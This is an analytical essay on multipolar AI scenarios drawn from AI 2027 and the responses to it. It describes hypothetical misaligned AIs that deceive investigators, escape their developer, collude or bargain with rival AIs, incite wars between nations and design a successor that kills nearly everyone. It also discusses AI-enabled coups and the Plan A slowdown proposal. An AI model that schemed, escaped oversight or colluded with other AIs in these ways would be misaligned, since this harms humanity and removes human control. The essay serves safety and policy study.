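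Three or four American systems of similar strength could notice the same thing. Whether that would help anyone depends mostly on the systems' goals, but also on their relative strength and their ability to keep promises to one another.

### Rivals that test one another

The AI Futures Project explored one possibility in its 2026 scenario, in which three American companies are close competitors. After someone leaks the memo about Agent-4, the President orders Agent-4 and Elara-3, the system built by Elaris Labs, to examine each other under government supervision. In a week, the two systems run hundreds of tests that human researchers would have needed months to devise. Elara-3 becomes confident that Agent-4 is working against people. But Agent-4 is smarter and casts enough doubt on Elara-3 that the human experts find the results ambiguous. They still think Agent-4 is more likely than not to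 be misaligned, and the President has it shut down.

The test helps because Elara-3 is mostly aligned, unlike any leading system in the Race ending. The scenario's main author, who signs as Steven, argues that with more companies at the frontier, at least one is more likely to get alignment right. Steven admits to being more optimistic about this than the rest of the team. The facts also support an aligned AI in an investigation, and people who believe it can give it more hardware. A misaligned AI has other advantages because it can break laws, cause harm and act without asking permission. Kokotajlo found the story a bit too fast and too optimistic, but added that such things happen quite often in the group's tabletop exercises.

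A misaligned system might also expose a rival if it expected to gain the rival's chips or customers. This would be risky, because people who learn that one AI has deceived them will examine the others more closely. Even Elara-3 has to run under strict controls while experts continue testing it. If every leading system is hiding something, each may do better by keeping quiet.

An AI system can help catch a more capable one, as Agent-3 does with Agent-4 in AI 2027. But any system doing this needs access to the other one, and people who will act on what it finds.

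### Why the systems might fail together

AI 2027 attributes Agent-4's misalignment to its training, which mostly rewards success at difficult tasks. The training can't distinguish honest answers from ones that only look honest, except on a narrow range of checkable questions. Any company that trains its AI this way would have the same problem. Since the real companies hire one another's researchers and some train on rivals' outputs, they probably share both methods and mistakes.

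Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose each system has a 70% chance of being misaligned. If the failures are independent, three systems are much safer than one. But each system's risk would also be 70% if the standard training method had a 60% chance of failing everywhere and each company still had a 25% chance of failing by itself when the method worked.

| Systems | All misaligned, independent failures | All misaligned, shared cause | At least one misaligned, shared cause |
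|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 49% | 63% | 78% |
| 3 | 34% | 61% | 83% |
| 4 | 24% | 60% | 87% |

If misalignment has a shared cause, the chance that all the systems are misaligned falls by only ten percentage points when three more are added. Adding them also raises the chance that at least one is misaligned, and one may be enough to cause a catastrophe if it doesn't need help.

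A company that trains its AI differently therefore adds more protection than one that copies the leader. Elaris does this for a while in the 2026 scenario by keeping its AI's reasoning readable after OpenBrain and NeuroMorph have stopped doing so, and it is slower as a result.

Two AIs with the same fault are not necessarily allies. If training leaves each of them with a drive to gain influence for itself, they can't both get what they want, so they would have to fight or reach an agreement.

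### Why two AIs might not trust a deal

Gatlen, whose response to AI 2027 also questioned the absence of other American companies, gives a numerical example in which Agent-5 and DeepCent's AI can either fight or agree to a lottery in which the loser is deleted.

| | Agent-5 takes control | DeepCent's AI takes control | Both destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open conflict | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Lottery | 80% | 20% | 0% |

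If each AI cares only about its own chance of taking control, both gain from the lottery because it doubles that chance. Agent-5 gains from any lottery that gives it more than 40%, and DeepCent's AI from any that gives it more than 10%, so any split between 40–60 and 90–10 is better for both than fighting. The 80–20 split preserves their four-to-one odds in a fight. If they shared equally the 50 points they save by not fighting, the split would be 65–35. They could haggle over the split for some time, though both would be worse off if the haggling ended in war.

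The AIs' ability to enforce an agreement is more doubtful than their willingness to make one. Gatlen puts the chance that DeepCent's AI could do enough damage to make a deal worthwhile for Agent-5 at about 70%, if negotiating had no downside. But whichever AI lost the draw would have no reason to accept deletion, and both know this. Deletion would leave the loser no chance of taking control, while fighting would still give DeepCent's AI a 10% chance or Agent-5 a 40% chance. They would need a third party stronger than both to carry out the deletion, and Gatlen points out that there isn't one.

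Kokotajlo and colleagues propose a way round this. The two AIs design a successor, Consensus-1, that serves a compromise between their goals, and both countries replace their old systems with it in stages. If one side breaks the agreement when the replacement is 30% complete, it has to fight all of the other side's infrastructure, plus the 30% of its own that already runs Consensus-1. Cheating therefore gets more dangerous as the replacement goes on. Unlike the loser of a lottery, neither AI has to give up everything for nothing, because the successor pursues part of each one's goals.

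Gatlen doubts that this would work either. A weaker AI can't easily check whether a much stronger one is designing the successor honestly. Gatlen also sees a 90% chance that Agent-5 would need more than a year to extract its own values and transfer them accurately. The second objection doesn't rule out the bargain, since in the story the AIs come to terms in early 2028 and the replacement happens in 2029. Checking is the more serious problem, but it gets easier as the two AIs get closer in ability. A close race may therefore make this kind of bargain easier to reach, which is bad for people if nobody represents them in the negotiations.

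### What people would get from a bargain

In AI 2027, humans get nothing from the bargain between the AIs. The public treaty promises that Consensus-1 will aim for both America and China to flourish, but Consensus-1's real goals are a mixture of the goals of the two AIs that designed it, and it kills nearly everyone in 2030.

The 2026 scenario ends with a bargain among three AIs. Agent-4 has escaped from OpenBrain and allied with Deep-2, DeepCent's system. The two have enough weapons to do terrible damage, though they would probably lose a war against America and Elara-3. They offer to leave Earth alone in return for most of the rest of the universe. Deep-2 gets half of space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 looks after the last quarter for America and its allies. Elara-3 accepts less than its strength would justify because it wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause.

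People survive in that story because one of the three bargainers is on their side. But until factories can make enough chips that run only the new treaty system, enforcing the deal requires governments to shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and inspect the rest.

Three or more AIs might struggle to agree on how to divide control, a further complication that neither scenario explores. Suppose three equally strong systems plan to take a third each. Any two could exclude the other and take half each. The excluded system could then offer one of them slightly more than half to change sides, and so on, because a better offer could undo any division. Bargaining might drag on, or an excluded system might turn to people for help and tell them what the others are planning. That would give governments a chance to intervene that they don't have when two AIs settle everything between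 themselves.

But an excluded AI isn't necessarily an ally. After America and China have both stopped running Agent-4, it offers its services to dozens of other governments as protection against American dominance, and more than a dozen begin using it.

### When they would fight instead

Two AIs that would both lose by fighting might still fight if their relative strength is changing quickly. A system that expects to be much weaker next month has a reason to act now, and it can put little trust in a rival's promise that the rival will soon be strong enough to break. During an intelligence explosion, the balance could shift this much within weeks.

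Agent-4 and Deep-2 are in this position in late 2027. They expect America's chips to let Elara-3 far surpass them, and they put their chance of taking over at only 10%, so they try to improve it by setting countries against one another. Iran attacks an Elaris datacenter in the United Arab Emirates with drones, and Russia and China warn that further AI progress could justify a nuclear response. The AIs turn to bargaining only after America responds with restraint. Without that restraint, a war between AIs that cared very little about Earth might have killed a great many people.

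The stronger side can also have a reason to strike first. Kokotajlo makes this point about companies and countries in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026. He argues that if a few companies in one country had armies of superintelligences, that country could destroy its competitors and would know that its advantage would disappear if it waited.

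If one AI system were far more capable than its rivals, a fight between them would be short and one-sided, since the leader would have a decisive strategic advantage. A moderate gap would probably be the most destructive, because the weaker side couldn't expect to win but could still ruin what the winner stood to gain.

### Defenders with AI of their own

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, thinks AI 2027 makes takeover look too easy. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he argues that the leading AI in the story gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they were, even though people in the same story cure most diseases by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, he adds, the second strongest should be able to put air filters, lamps and sensors in buildings.

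For airborne disease, for example, he estimates that better air might cut transmission by a factor of four, telling people immediately that they are infected by a factor of three, and strengthening the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut transmission by a factor of 18, enough to stop measles from spreading. He makes similar arguments about hacking, where developers with good AI could find the bugs in their software before releasing it, and about persuasion, where each person could have an AI adviser only slightly less capable than the persuader. The defences don't have to be perfect, because an AI that already has a powerful position may not risk an attack that could partly fail.

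Buterin says defence can work only if the leading AI does not control all local security forces, cannot hack every country's defences at once, and does not dominate public information so thoroughly that nobody bothers to prepare. He also concedes that defence is unrealistic when one actor gets very far ahead.

How far behind a rival can safely be depends on the kind of attack. If the attack relies on factory output, Buterin's case is strong whether the rival is one month or six months behind. AI 2027 gives its robot economy a doubling time of about a year or less. At one doubling a year, a rival that started with the same resources one month after the leader would have 94% as many robots, and one that started six months after would have 71%. By the time of the attack in mid-2030, even the slower rival would have the technology of late 2029 and would have completed perhaps a year and a half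 of production.

The argument is weaker for the winter of 2027, when Agent-5 is winning the trust of officials. AI 2027 describes that December as probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of keeping control. A rival one month behind would have something like the Agent-5 of November, which could check Agent-5's advice fairly well. A rival six months behind would have something like the Agent-3 of June, and Agent-3 couldn't understand Agent-4's internal language. The second rival's AI might therefore be good enough to help defend buildings but far too weak to protect a government from bad advice. The defenders may never get to build anything if Agent-5 gains control of the government first.

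Buterin's argument also requires the second-strongest AI to be on the defenders' side. In AI 2027, that AI is DeepCent's, and it joins the attack.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, argued in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) that people could lose everything even if the AIs stay evenly matched, none of them plots against anyone, and each does what its owner wants. In his main story, competing companies adopt AI tools that do the work of managers. The companies that automate most do best, and before long they trade mainly with one another. People notice that this network of companies no longer serves them, but by then it is too well defended and too closely tied to their basic needs to switch off. It eventually uses up resources that humans need and machines don't, such as drinking water and oxygen.

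No single AI causes this. If one company held back, another would take its customers, so replacing any one participant would change little. Critch concludes that aligning each AI with its owner isn't enough.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to whole societies. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over these roles, they have less reason to serve people. People's losses of influence in different areas also reinforce one another. For example, a company that no longer needs human workers can use its money to influence laws, and a government that gets its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters. Kokotajlo has the same worry about governments whose citizens have become "just mouths to feed."

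This outcome requires much less of the AIs than the other outcomes do. They only have to be close enough in strength that nobody can safely stop competing. They don't need secret goals or a way to enforce promises.

One objection is that AIs that truly served their owners would warn them and help them agree on limits. Owners would also lose their share of the economy slowly. Someone who spent a tenth of their returns and reinvested the rest, while everyone else reinvested everything, would still have half of their original share after the economy had grown a thousandfold. That is a fair answer for people who own a lot, but most people live mainly on wages and would have little to reinvest if those disappeared. For them, the question is whether governments that no longer needed workers would share the wealth.

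### Too much power in a few hands

A single AI that served everyone would avoid the competition that Critch describes, but somebody would have to control it. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) treat that control as a danger in itself. People who seize power have always needed soldiers, officials and other helpers, who can refuse, but AI could replace them. They warn about AI systems that are loyal, openly or secretly, to a leader instead of an institution, and about small groups with exclusive access to the most capable systems. The danger is greater when one project is far ahead of all the others, because nobody outside it has a comparable AI to help them detect or resist an attempt to seize power.

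The report's argument applies to the Slowdown ending, which is supposed to be the good one. In that ending, OpenBrain's AI is aligned and obeys a committee of at most twenty executives and officials, so people are protected from the AI but not from the committee.

A handful of companies would be only a modest improvement over one. In the summary of an earlier interview by Rodriguez, Kokotajlo imagines one to five companies, each running a million copies of its one to three smartest models. Because copies of a model share its values, he estimates that about ten minds would decide almost everything. He told 80,000 Hours that a dozen chief executives and three presidents could still form an oligarchy.

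Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends acting beforehand by spreading datacenters and the chip supply chain across democratic countries and keeping the best AI available to many parties. Buterin also wants wide access, because it would help defenders. He worries that a well-meaning effort to help one trustworthy company win would leave everyone else without protection if that company's AI turned out to be misaligned.

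### The proposal to wait until 2040

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, a plan meant to address misaligned AI and concentrated power together. It is another year-by-year story, but the group presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the story, America and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

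Kokotajlo sums up the plan in four principles. Governments would ban rapid intelligence explosions, so AI would improve every year at a more ordinary pace. Companies would publish nearly all their research, or as he put it in Axios' *First look*, "everything but the model weights." Several companies in several countries would reach roughly the same level, which he expects to happen naturally once nobody is racing ahead in secret. Finally, progress would have to be reversible, because the world would have many more chips by the 2030s, and if the deal collapsed, a new race would go even faster than the old one. Each side would therefore build new datacenters where the other could destroy them without starting a war. America might put some in Mongolia, and China some in Canada.

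Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) explains how two countries that don't trust each other could keep such a deal. They would jointly control the supply of new chips, track down about 98.5% of the existing ones and move them to datacenters that both sides can inspect. The group estimates that a secret project using the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. Both countries would raise a shared limit on AI ability, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts. Those AIs would work on alignment inside guarded datacenters while AIs from other companies and countries watched them.

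The plan uses rivalry between AI systems as a safeguard only while they are not capable enough to outwit everyone. It also depends on the systems having different faults. Publishing every training method could make their faults more alike, because companies could copy whichever method worked best, along with any undiscovered flaw. But many more people would be looking for the flaw, including competitors with a reason to find it, and they would have years to do so. The monitoring AIs would be most useful if their developers had deliberately trained them in different ways.

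Kokotajlo wants power spread out because he expects that whoever controls AI will eventually control nearly everything. Open research would let outsiders see which values a company had trained into its AI. The plan also pays every citizen a dividend. Its forecast is that only 8% of Americans will have jobs by 2036 or 2037, and the dividend would leave the rest with some economic power. This partly answers the concern in *Gradual Disempowerment*, although the government could stop paying the dividend.

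Séb Krier thinks Plan A would itself concentrate power, by letting an elite decide which research to permit and capping the world's computing power and robots. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* replies that the deal creates no global planner. American and Chinese regulators would jointly ban only the most dangerous lines of research, and the public could see the evidence for each ban. The reply is right that no single body would be in charge, but two governments that together control the supply of chips would still have enormous power over everyone else. Kokotajlo concedes that openness wouldn't be enough to stop a president determined to become a dictator.

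The plan puts the chance that governments adopt it, or something like it, at between 5% and 20%. Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if they do. He now thinks America should regulate its own companies first, then invite China to do the same. Chinese developers rely heavily on American progress, so he expects a slowdown in America to slow them as well.
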